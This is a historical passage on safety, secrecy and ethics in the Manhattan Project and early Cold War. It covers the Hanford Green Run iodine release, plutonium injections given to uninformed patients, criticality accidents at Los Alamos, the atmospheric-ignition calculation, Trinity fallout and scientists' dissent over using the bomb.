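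The Army wanted Feynman to give the staff at Oak Ridge instructions without explaining the physics. He replied that they could not follow safety rules reliably unless they understood them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to do in case of difficulty, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the danger arose. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained the physics to the company's engineers, who redesigned the plant.

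This account comes largely from Feynman, who liked to entertain. He was also sure that the plant would have blown up without the changes, which no one can check. But a 1958 accident at Oak Ridge showed that the hazard was real. Enriched uranium solution collected in a drum and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation, though all of them survived.

Secrecy caused the problem and made it hard to fix, because anyone who noticed it needed permission to explain it. Feynman had an advantage over Frank McWade, the inspector of the airship R101, whose superiors could approve the airship without him. The colonel could have overruled Feynman too, but with no other experts to vouch for the plant, he would have had to take responsibility himself.

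### General Electric, production pressure and waste

General Electric (GE) replaced Du Pont as Hanford's operator on 1 September 1946. GE had needed persuading, and its president, Charles Wilson, accepted in May on condition that the government would cover the company's costs and protect it from liability for hazards of "an unusual and unpredictable nature". GE could also withdraw if it found the coming atomic energy law unacceptable. Four months after GE took over, ownership of Hanford also passed from the Army to the civilian AEC.

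The reactors were already wearing out. Neutrons had displaced atoms in the graphite, as Wigner had predicted in 1942, and the blocks were swelling and bending the tubes inside them. Bent fuel tubes were a nuisance, but a bent control-rod channel could delay the rod in an emergency. In March 1946, while Du Pont was still the operator, the Army shut down B and reduced the power of D and F to prolong their lives. In 1947 GE's researchers found that running the graphite hotter let many displaced atoms return to their places, which stopped the swelling.

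Pressure for plutonium soon increased. President Truman learned in the spring of 1947 that the United States had no atomic bomb ready to use. It had thirteen by the end of the year and fifty in 1948. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to Berlin, the military chiefs asked for more weapons, and GE restarted the B reactor by July 1948.

Production also affected where GE built new reactors. In December 1947 the AEC decided to build one beside the D reactor, so that the new reactor could use D's waterworks when D failed. The AEC's military advisers pointed out that having reactors so close together increased the danger from an accident or an enemy attack. The wartime builders had kept their reactors miles apart. But GE fitted the new reactors with more control and safety rods than Du Pont had used, because it expected to run them at higher power.

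*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that by 1950 the AEC's expert committee on reactor safety feared a larger explosion at Hanford than anyone had imagined, while GE trusted its own accident estimates.

Waste received much less attention than reactors. The separation plants dissolved used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and the leftover liquid went into steel tanks. The Nuclear Museum attributes about 85 per cent of the radioactive waste from wartime bomb materials to such plants. The tanks also held most of the original uranium. In 1947 and 1948 the AEC pressed for a new process to recover it, chiefly because it feared a shortage of ore.

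In early 1947 GE, a private contractor, was building permanent houses for its workers and tanks to store waste. Walter Williams, production director of the new civilian AEC, disapproved because he wanted GE to concentrate on facilities that would produce plutonium. GE may have found tanks and houses easier to build than reactors, but the episode does not fit the idea that companies cut corners and governments restrain them.

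### The iodine release of December 1949

Hanford's most immediate danger to its neighbours was iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine. It escaped as a gas from the dissolving fuel and left through tall chimneys. The body concentrates iodine in the thyroid gland, where the radiation can cause cancer. Scientists measured the releases in curies. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.

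Hanford's largest releases of radioactive iodine came in the rush of the war and just after it. ACHRE puts the total for 1944 to 1947 at nearly 685,000 curies, more than nine-tenths of the 739,000 that the National Park Service gives for 1944 to 1972. Du Pont, which had insisted on spare tubes, also ran the plant for most of this early period, though it knew less about the risk and had no iodine filters.

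The Army and Du Pont also hid the iodine problem. In 1946 two security agents took Karl Herde, a Du Pont biologist, around nearby farms and introduced him as an Agriculture Department specialist. He held a radiation instrument against the animals' throats while the agents distracted the owners. Herde thought news of iodine in the region would have had "a tremendous public relations impact".

Conditions improved under the AEC. In 1947 its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford's operators stored used fuel longer before dissolving it, timed releases for better weather, and from 1948 cleaned the gas with scrubbers, which removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine. By 1949 daily releases had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

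Storage was so effective because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. A quarter of it remains after 16 days and about one part in 2,400 after 90, so fuel cooled for 16 days contains about 600 times as much iodine-131 as the same fuel cooled for 90.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to work out how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Plutonium plants release radioactive gas, which aircraft might be able to detect. But earlier that year, instruments on an aircraft had failed to detect Hanford's gas more than two miles from the plant, because its emissions had fallen so low. On 25 October, representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and GE agreed to increase Hanford's emissions for one experiment. Earlier that month, the AEC had decided to publish a pamphlet about radioactive waste, partly to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria".

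The experiment, later called the Green Run because it used fresh, or "green", fuel, took place on the night of 2–3 December. Operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the recorded release as 7,800 curies of iodine and about 20,000 of xenon, a less hazardous gas. The planners had predicted just under 4,000 curies of iodine. A later estimate put the iodine release at about 11,000 curies.

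The weather also didn't match the plan, which called for conditions that would keep the gas off the ground. The gas lingered near Hanford for several days. ACHRE reports that radioactivity on plants reached 400 times the level that Hanford then allowed permanently, and that radioactivity in animal thyroids reached about 80 times the limit. An aircraft still detected the cloud more than 100 miles away.

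Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's radiation safety department, told ACHRE that he decided to go ahead and recalled no pressure from the Air Force. But GAO found another official who remembered that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had made the decision. Both memories are more than forty years old, and no document seems to settle which is right. By GAO's account, GE's safety department had day-to-day authority over when the plant could process fuel, so it presumably could have stopped the event.

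After the test, Herbert Parker, who had led that department's work at Hanford since the war, called the risk to personnel negligible but warned that his staff would resist another such test. No one at the time estimated the dose to people outside the site. Scientists did not yet know that children would receive most of their dose by drinking milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

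ACHRE considers the effects of the Green Run on public health quite limited, since it accounted for about one per cent of the iodine released in Hanford's worst years. The plant had emitted about as much as the Green Run in an average week of 1945. Many people who lived downwind blame Hanford for their thyroid disease and cancers. The plant's emissions as a whole may have caused some of these illnesses, but it would be very hard to trace an individual case to the Green Run, which took place on one December night.

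The Green Run seems to have produced modest intelligence gains. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's secret histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on methods for detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine measurements instead.

The public learned of the release in 1986. Mark Goodman, a researcher who studied such experiments, writes that the government acknowledged the release's intelligence purpose only in 1993. The Air Force had a reason to conceal its methods from the Soviet Union, but officials could have warned residents to stay indoors without saying why, though nobody could have advised them about the milk.

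### Operator, Cold War or agency

The change of operator from Du Pont to GE explains little about why Hanford was so cautious with its reactors yet deliberately polluted its surroundings. Releases were highest under Du Pont and fell sharply under GE. Many people also stayed through the change. Parker had come to Hanford in 1944, and Healy's interview in DOE's *Human Radiation Experiments* covers his early career with Du Pont. Du Pont might have refused the Air Force, but its part in the disguised farm visits gives no strong reason to think so.

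The Cold War explains the motive and the timing much better. The Air Force would very probably not have asked for the release that autumn without the Soviet test. But military pressure only made the experiment attractive, not unavoidable, since international tension had been rising since 1946 and Hanford was reducing its emissions for most of that time.

The AEC's structure best explains why the experiment met so little resistance. The AEC owned the plant, wanted the plutonium, paid GE and set the safety standards. It could order cleaner chimneys in 1948 and agree to bypass the equipment in 1949 without asking anyone outside the secret programme. GE's safety staff could object, but they worked for the contractor and had no independent body to appeal to. The Army had held much the same powers during the war, so the civilian AEC inherited this weakness.

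## Radiation limits, human experiments and the Trinity test, 1942–1947

The exposure limits in force at Hanford during the Green Run grew out of the work of two wartime medical organisations. In 1942 the Met Lab at the University of Chicago set up a Health Division under Robert Stone, a radiologist from the University of California. In 1943 General Groves created an Army Medical Section under Stafford Warren and gave it authority over Stone's division.

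### The Health Division and the Medical Section

The Met Lab's physicists had worried about their own safety from the start. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014) quotes Arthur Compton's recollection that they knew few early experimenters with radioactivity had lived long, and they expected to handle materials millions of times more active. Compton gave Stone's division two equally important aims, to protect the project's workers and to protect the public from its operations. Stone's staff needed to find out how much radiation a person could tolerate, how to detect harm early and how to treat it.

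Stone depended on the Manhattan District for money and permission to do this research. The District was already building its plants, so the doctors were under pressure to accept the limits industry had used before the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves lost patience with scientists who wanted to study hazards that were still abstract, because the studies might slow the work. He chose Warren partly because Warren had worked for the Eastman Company in Rochester and understood industrial production. Warren became one of Groves's few confidants and his personal doctor.

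In *Atomic Bodies, Atomic Landscapes*, the historian Joshua McGuffie (2023) similarly argues that the Medical Section's doctors and biologists served the government's goals by using their research to make the case that plutonium production and bomb tests could be safe. But Warren did not simply speak for Groves. After the first bomb test, he gave the general very unwelcome advice about where to hold the next one.

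The two organisations disagreed mainly about how much research the project needed and who should control it. Both used the same basic limit for radiation from outside the body, a tolerance dose of 0.1 roentgen a day.

That number came from X-ray clinics. In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Mutscheller studied well-run X-ray rooms whose staff seemed healthy. He proposed that a worker could safely receive, each month, one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. If reddening takes about 600 roentgens, the limit is

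600 ÷ 100 ÷ 30 days = 0.2 roentgen a day

An American advisory committee halved this limit to 0.1 roentgens a day in 1934. The evidence was weak, since Mutscheller had looked at few people and cancer can take decades to appear. Someone who received the full dose on 300 days a year would get 30 roentgens, six times the current annual limit for American radiation workers.

The project enforced the limit with film badges and pocket meters that recorded each worker's exposure, and doctors took regular blood counts. These methods could show that a worker had spent too long near a source of gamma rays, if he wore his badge, but they were almost useless for detecting plutonium inside the body.

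### How much plutonium a worker could carry

The doctors set a maximum body burden for materials that lodge in the body, which was the largest amount a worker could carry permanently. They started from the existing limit for radium, which had poisoned the watch-dial painters. An expert committee had set that limit at 0.1 microgram shortly before the war. The committee's chairman, Robley Evans, said the members chose a level they would have accepted for their own wives or daughters.

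According to ACHRE, the limit for plutonium then changed three times in about seven years. The Manhattan District first adopted 5 micrograms, by comparing the energy that plutonium and radium give off. By the spring of 1945, animal experiments showed that plutonium, unlike radium, settled in the part of the bone most involved in growth. In May, Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, supported a limit of 1 microgram. He wrote that this would take care of the "medico-legal aspect" and, more importantly, leave only a small chance of poisoning someone if plutonium turned out to be worse than expected.

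In September 1949 American, British and Canadian experts reduced the limit to 0.1 microgram, because animal tests suggested that plutonium was up to fifteen times as toxic as radium. Langham now objected, telling the AEC in January 1950 that the new figure might add millions of dollars to the cost of buildings at Los Alamos. He also gave scientific reasons for thinking it too low. Four days later he met four other experts in Washington, with nobody taking minutes, and the AEC's medical director, Shields Warren, authorised 0.5 microgram.

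The final figure was ten times stricter than the first and may have been scientifically reasonable. But the laboratory that would have had to pay for a lower limit took part in the meeting, and the workers did not. Stone's division had also worked in secret, so civilian control would not by itself have given the workers a say.

### Eighteen patients

A limit on plutonium in the body is useful only if doctors can measure how much is there. In January 1944 the chemist Glenn Seaborg warned Stone, the civilian doctor at Chicago, that even a few tens of micrograms might be harmful, and asked for an urgent programme to trace plutonium through the body. Stone replied that human tracer studies "have long since been planned", although official descriptions of the programme had never mentioned them.

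The need became more urgent in August 1944, when a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos. The vial held 10 milligrams of plutonium, the laboratory's whole supply, and he swallowed some of it. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped his stomach and told him to recover the plutonium from the contents. Hempelmann could not tell how much remained in Mastick's body, so he asked Robert Oppenheimer to authorise research.

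Oppenheimer approved work on detecting plutonium but wanted any biological studies, which he thought might involve people, done elsewhere. Nine days later, Hempelmann met Stafford Warren and others, and they agreed to experiment on animals and humans. In March 1945, urine tests suggested that some Los Alamos workers had close to or more than 1 microgram of plutonium in their bodies. Hempelmann then proposed injecting a hospital patient with 1 to 10 micrograms and measuring how much the patient excreted. Oppenheimer sent the proposal to Warren with his "personal endorsement".

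Doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. Eleven were patients at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at the Army's hospital in Oak Ridge. None of the patients could benefit medically. The researchers expected no immediate illness from such small amounts, and apparently none occurred, but they knew that plutonium might cause cancer ten or twenty years later.

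The hospitals handled that risk very differently. Chicago gave the highest doses and chose patients who were apparently dying, at least two of whom died within a year. Rochester's doctors avoided cancer patients because the disease might distort the measurements, and preferred people who could benefit from a month or more in hospital. This choice produced better data, but it meant that patients might live long enough to develop a cancer, and one of them lived until 1984.

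What the patients heard varied too, according to ACHRE:

- At Oak Ridge, a doctor who said he had injected Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent.
- At Chicago, an investigator recalled telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients" but might help others. This wrongly suggested that it might help them.
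- At California, by a second-hand account, patients heard that the substance resembled others used to control growth. A 1946 letter suggests that doctors gave some injections without telling the patient anything.
- At Rochester, all the evidence suggests that the patients did not know they were part of an experiment.

When the AEC investigated in 1974, it found medical charts for 16 of the 18 patients. Only Elmer Allen's contained any record of consent. University of California doctors injected him in July 1947, after the AEC had begun to require such a record. Even so, he probably did not learn that the injection could not help him.

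The universities' own doctors selected patients, gave the injections and collected the samples. Rochester's staff also injected six patients with uranium, raising the dose to find the smallest amount that would cause detectable damage, and reportedly found it in the sixth. Five others received polonium, apparently as volunteers. Experiments on uninformed patients were fairly common in American hospitals in the 1940s, so the Army did not introduce the practice, but it supplied the plutonium, a military reason for using it and the secrecy that kept other doctors from criticising the work.

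The Army also stopped the injections for a time. In 1946 Joseph Hamilton, the civilian scientist who ran the California experiments, asked for more plutonium for "certain human studies". In December Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan District issued an order refusing to authorize such work under the Army's contract. By then the Army had allowed 17 injections.

ACHRE concluded, with one member dissenting, that the experiments were unethical, except possibly those with polonium. It also accepted that the plutonium results had protected workers. Langham used them to develop a way of estimating from urine how much plutonium was in a person's body, and nuclear plants were still using a version of it in the 1990s. The AEC later received letters from people volunteering for radiation research, so the doctors could probably have obtained the same measurements honestly, which makes the deception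 harder to excuse.

### Keeping the records secret

The AEC took over responsibility for the injections on 1 January 1947. A few weeks earlier, Hymer Friedell, Warren's deputy in the Army's Medical Section, had recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought the secrecy rules no longer protected anything in it.

The civilian agency, the AEC, reversed this. One of its reviewers wrote in February that the report was dangerous because it described experiments on humans, and that without the proper documents the government faced a "devastating lawsuit". According to ACHRE, the AEC restricted the report again on 31 March. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a general instruction from that year, in which the AEC asked its staff not to release any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result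 in legal suits", and to classify such documents "secret".

In July 1947 an official at Argonne, the Met Lab's successor, passed on the view of its biology and health directors that release would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused because the patients had received the material for no therapeutic purpose, not for reasons of national security.

At the same time, the AEC was improving its rules. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote in April 1947 that human research must offer some hope of benefit to the patient and that two doctors must certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing". These requirements were strict for the time. But the AEC would declassify only experiments that met them, and none of the 17 earlier plutonium injections did, so the new rules became a reason not to tell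 those patients about the injections.

The secrecy was never complete. A technical history published in 1951 included a version of the Chicago work, and Langham briefly mentioned the subjects at an open conference in 1956. A specialist could have learned of the experiments this way, but the patients and their families had no such chance. In 1955 Hempelmann suggested that researchers following up AEC workers pose as life insurance agents, remarking that workers were harder to deceive than hospital patients.

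When government-funded doctors examined three surviving patients who had been injected with plutonium in the 1940s, they concealed the purpose from two and misled the third. These examinations took place in 1973. President Clinton apologised in the 1990s. The Department of Energy reports that the government settled with all 16 families who came forward.

### Daghlian and Slotin

Two Los Alamos physicists died from experiments they were running themselves. Both were measuring how close a ball of plutonium was to criticality. A heavy or light metal around the ball reflects escaping neutrons back into it, so the experimenter can approach a chain reaction by adding the metal a little at a time. If he adds too much, the reaction grows faster than he can respond.

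On 21 August 1945, about a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a plutonium core. He dropped a brick onto the core, and there was a flash of blue light. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core and holding it open with a screwdriver. Seven other people were in the room when the screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later.

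The dose limit played little part in either experiment. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948) records that nobody was wearing a safety badge in either accident. In Slotin's case the badges were in a lead box about 100 feet away. Immediately after the flash, Slotin asked for someone to put them on the assembly, thinking they would show how much radiation people had received. His colleague Raemer Schreiber did so at great personal risk, but the neutrons had already gone and the film in the badges was of little use.

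The investigators had to estimate roughly how many neutrons had passed through the men from blood samples, since neutrons make some of the sodium in blood radioactive. The physicists also estimated the number of fissions in the Slotin accident from readings taken around the core later that day. Their estimates ranged from about 4 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵, more than a tenfold difference. They thought Daghlian might have survived if he had left at once instead of staying to take the assembly apart, which greatly increased the dose to his hands and arms.

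The men who accepted these risks understood the physics very well and could have refused. The war with Japan was effectively over, so it does not explain the hurry. Expertise and shared danger had made them comfortable with a method that relied mainly on a hand or a screwdriver for safety.

Los Alamos continued to do criticality experiments by hand after Daghlian's death and stopped only after Slotin's. From 1947, its staff used remotely controlled machines to move the pieces together from about a quarter of a mile away. The laboratory could have separated people from the assembly earlier, though building the equipment would have taken time. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army, and apparently neither the university nor the Army insisted on this separation before Slotin's death.

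### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Since July 1942, the physicists had worried about a much larger danger, that a fission bomb would start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley that month to discuss the design of a bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller raised the possibility of atmospheric fusion, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, but only at enormous temperatures, which a bomb might supply. The physicists mainly feared that nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse with each other, and Wiescher and Langanke add that they also considered nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour.

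Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world* retells Compton's account, in which the two men drove to a lake so they could talk in secret. Bethe and others soon calculated that the air would not ignite.

The fullest surviving version of the argument dates from the year after the first test. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it as a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They reasoned that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They defined a safety factor:

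safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If this is above 1 at every temperature, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

To estimate the gain, they deliberately assumed the worst. They measured energy in MeV, or millions of electronvolts, and expressed temperature in the same unit. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei. The report treats each as a target with an area of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly its full size, and assumes that every hit causes fusion. At 10 MeV the nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres a second, so the number of reactions each nucleus undergoes per second is

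(4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 150,000

The report allows 17.7 MeV for each reaction, the most that seemed possible. Two nuclei take part, so the gain per nucleus is

150,000 × 17.7 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.3 million MeV a second

The loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy in collisions with nuclei and give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. This radiation escapes without keeping the heated region hot because air is so transparent to it. The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature the physicists considered, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the safety factor reached its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. On the figures above, each nucleus would then lose roughly 2.1 million MeV a second while gaining 1.3 million.

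The physicists called the decline disquieting, but they had greatly exaggerated the danger, so a factor of 1.6 is more reassuring than it sounds for a calculation about the survival of life on Earth. Real nitrogen nuclei would fuse much less often than once per collision, and the report left out several processes that would have drained more energy.

No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature anyway. The hot region has to be large enough to hold most of the fast particles that fusion produces, and the report considers a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, which contains some 3 × 10³¹ nuclei. To reach 10 MeV, each nucleus needs about 15 MeV, or about 5 × 10³² MeV in total. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits. Heating the nuclei alone would therefore take the complete fission of about a thousand tonnes, and the first bomb contained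 about six kilograms of plutonium. The report also estimates that at most one per cent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the nuclei.

The report also considers hydrogen bombs, which might be more dangerous because less of their energy turns into radiation at once. But in a larger ball of hot air, the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy. The report concludes that this effect, called Compton scattering, would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

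Even so, the report ends by noting a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It adds that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres could still cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints a passage from it. Compton reportedly told her that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

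When a professor of radiation physics repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. The physicist Adrian Kent later asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) reports that Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

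Bethe was almost certainly right about the calculation. The 1946 report contains no probability, and Kent could find nothing in it from which to derive one. But as far as Kent knew, Compton never publicly corrected the interview. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what was reported, and that he regarded a risk of about three in a million as the borderline of what was acceptable.

The threshold matters even though the risk was imaginary. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. A government might accept that to prevent a Nazi victory. Compton had told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so he evidently took the trade-off seriously. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and nobody seems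 to have set a stricter threshold afterwards.

The people who checked the calculation all worked on the bomb. They were probably the only people who could check it properly, and they had a strong personal interest in getting it right. But Kent argues that physicists have no special competence to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and that society should agree on limits in advance and involve experts with no stake in the experiment. In 1945 no independent panel reviewed the result, and nobody consulted Congress, the public or other countries.

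State control made wider consultation harder because the whole project was secret. But when Compton and Oppenheimer first discussed the danger in 1942, university scientists still led the research, and they too kept it among themselves.

### Fallout from the Trinity test

The Army and Los Alamos tested the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets the night before on whether the test would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

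The main danger was radioactive dust. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains and falls out of the cloud downwind. The planners had thought much more about the blast, and they took fallout seriously only in the last months, after two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned about it. In June, James Nolan, an Army doctor at the laboratory, took a safety plan to Groves, who reportedly asked whether Nolan was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Groves worried that an evacuation would reveal the test, but he allowed preparations for one.

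The doctors appear to have set the limit for townspeople at about 75 roentgens over two weeks, well below a lethal dose. The workers' tolerance dose came to only 1.4 roentgens over the same period, so the Army was prepared to leave families in place at more than fifty times the rate it allowed its own staff. About 160 soldiers waited with vehicles to evacuate residents if the readings went higher.

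Weather should have decided the date of the Trinity test, because rain could bring radioactive dust down on a town and the wind determined which towns were in danger. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, preferred a later day, but a postponement would have meant that President Truman began talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam without knowing whether the bomb worked. Thunderstorms on the night of the test delayed it from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* presents the final timing as a compromise that gave up some secrecy for safety and diplomacy.

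The cloud drifted north-east. Monitors in cars followed it and measured between 15 and 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. At 15 roentgens an hour, a person would reach a worker's daily dose limit in 24 seconds. Nobody lived in the canyon, but the next day the monitors found a family about a mile away whose house they had not known about. The Army did not evacuate the family or anyone else.

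The Army did not warn residents before the test or tell them afterwards to avoid the dust. Its prepared press statement said an ammunition store had exploded. Some people later remembered ash falling like snow. Many collected rainwater from their roofs and drank milk from their own animals, so they probably swallowed radioactive material for days. Some cattle developed burns on their backs, and their hair grew back white. The Army bought several dozen of them.

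Secrecy can explain the silence before the test, but it explains much less after 6 August, when the government announced the atomic bomb and Hiroshima's destruction. By then, a short notice about water and milk would have revealed little, though much of the exposure had already happened.

Warren reported to Groves five days after the test. He found no house where the dose had been dangerous by the project's standards, but he called the dust a very serious potential hazard over an area roughly 90 miles long and 30 wide. He advised holding any repeat of the test at least 150 miles from any people. The Medical Section therefore recognised that the site was too small only after helping to carry out the test there. The next American tests took place at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1946, after the Navy had moved the islanders away.

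Nobody measured what residents had swallowed or breathed in, which makes their total doses very uncertain. A 2010 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that earlier assessments had largely left out doses from these sources, and that radiation near some homes had reached almost 10,000 times the rate now allowed in public areas. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute used old fallout measurements and interviews about diet to reconstruct the doses. They estimated that Trinity had probably caused several hundred cancers in New Mexico, mostly of the thyroid. That is a small fraction of all the cancers in the state over 75 years, so researchers cannot use statistics to identify the people concerned.

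In 1990, Congress passed a law to compensate people who had lived downwind of later tests in Nevada, but it left out New Mexico's residents. Congress added them in July 2025, almost 80 years after Trinity. Anyone who lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and developed one of the listed cancers can claim $100,000, or their family can if they have died. Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused the cancer, whereas Edward Nevin's family had been unable to prove that the bacteria released over San Francisco caused his illness.

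## Scientists' dissent and the fate of the wartime organisations, 1944–1954

While the Army prepared the Trinity test, some of the scientists who had started the project tried to influence what the government would do with the bomb. They had almost no effect in 1945. The next year they helped defeat a bill that would have preserved much of the military's power over atomic energy, but by 1954 the best known of the founders had lost his access to the programme.

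### The Franck Report

The Met Lab had finished most of its work on the Hanford reactors by 1944, which left its staff time to think about what would follow the war. Gosling reports that their "Prospectus on Nucleonics", issued in July 1944, called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict.

The Interim Committee, which advised the government on how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war, included Bush, Conant and several senior officials. Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi served as its Scientific Panel. Over lunch on 31 May 1945 the group discussed Lawrence's suggestion of demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese. They rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or put American prisoners in the area, and the weapon would lose its power to shock. They preferred to drop the bomb without warning on a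 war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's findings two days later. By 11 June seven of them had written a reply. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933. The members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Joyce Stearns, who was then the Met Lab's director.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that the United States could keep the bomb secret for a few years at most. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and the United States could not expect to monopolise the world's uranium. A larger arsenal would not make the country safe either, because an enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. Ten tons of nuclear explosive might destroy 500 square miles of American cities and industry. Apart from an international agreement,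 the only protection the group could think of was to scatter the population and factories of the big cities across the country.

They judged the attack on Japan by its effect on that agreement. They argued that other nations would not trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning, and then proposed to abolish it. They therefore wanted the bomb demonstrated to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If international control looked unlikely, they had doubts about even a demonstration, because secrecy would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead.

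Their forecast was good. They thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But they argued for delay on the assumption that rivals would be relying on guesswork, when Soviet agents had been sending information about the project since 1942, presumably without the group's knowledge.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides told him, untruthfully, that the Secretary was away, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton had attached a note complaining that the group ignored the lives the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. But according to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and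 the End of World War II* (2005), he also urged Stimson to study the report. It is uncertain whether Stimson read it, but he probably knew roughly what the Chicago group thought, because his assistant George Harrison summarised the basic arguments for him on 26 June.

### The scientists who advised using the bomb

The Scientific Panel reached the opposite conclusion. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote on 16 June that scientists disagreed about the first use of the bomb, but that they themselves could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created. This seems slightly inconsistent with their advice, because whether a demonstration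 would make Japan surrender was mainly a question about Japanese politics, and the panel's four physicists knew no more about that than Franck did.

The panel probably did not change the outcome, because the Interim Committee had already recommended an attack without warning, and it did so again on 21 June. The panel had also asked the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. The government largely ignored this request. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new and powerful weapon.

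Dissent from within the Interim Committee was no more successful. Ralph Bard, a committee member and the Under Secretary of the Navy, wrote a memorandum on 27 June saying that Japan should receive a preliminary warning, and Harrison sent it to Stimson the next day. Some evidence suggests that Bard also raised the matter with Truman, but Bard later denied that they had met, and Burr notes that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

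### Szilard's petition and the official route

Szilard had tried to reach the President that spring through James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum. On 3 July Szilard completed a petition asking Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. This version (Szilard 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*) won 59 signatures in Chicago, and he then softened it to attract more support.

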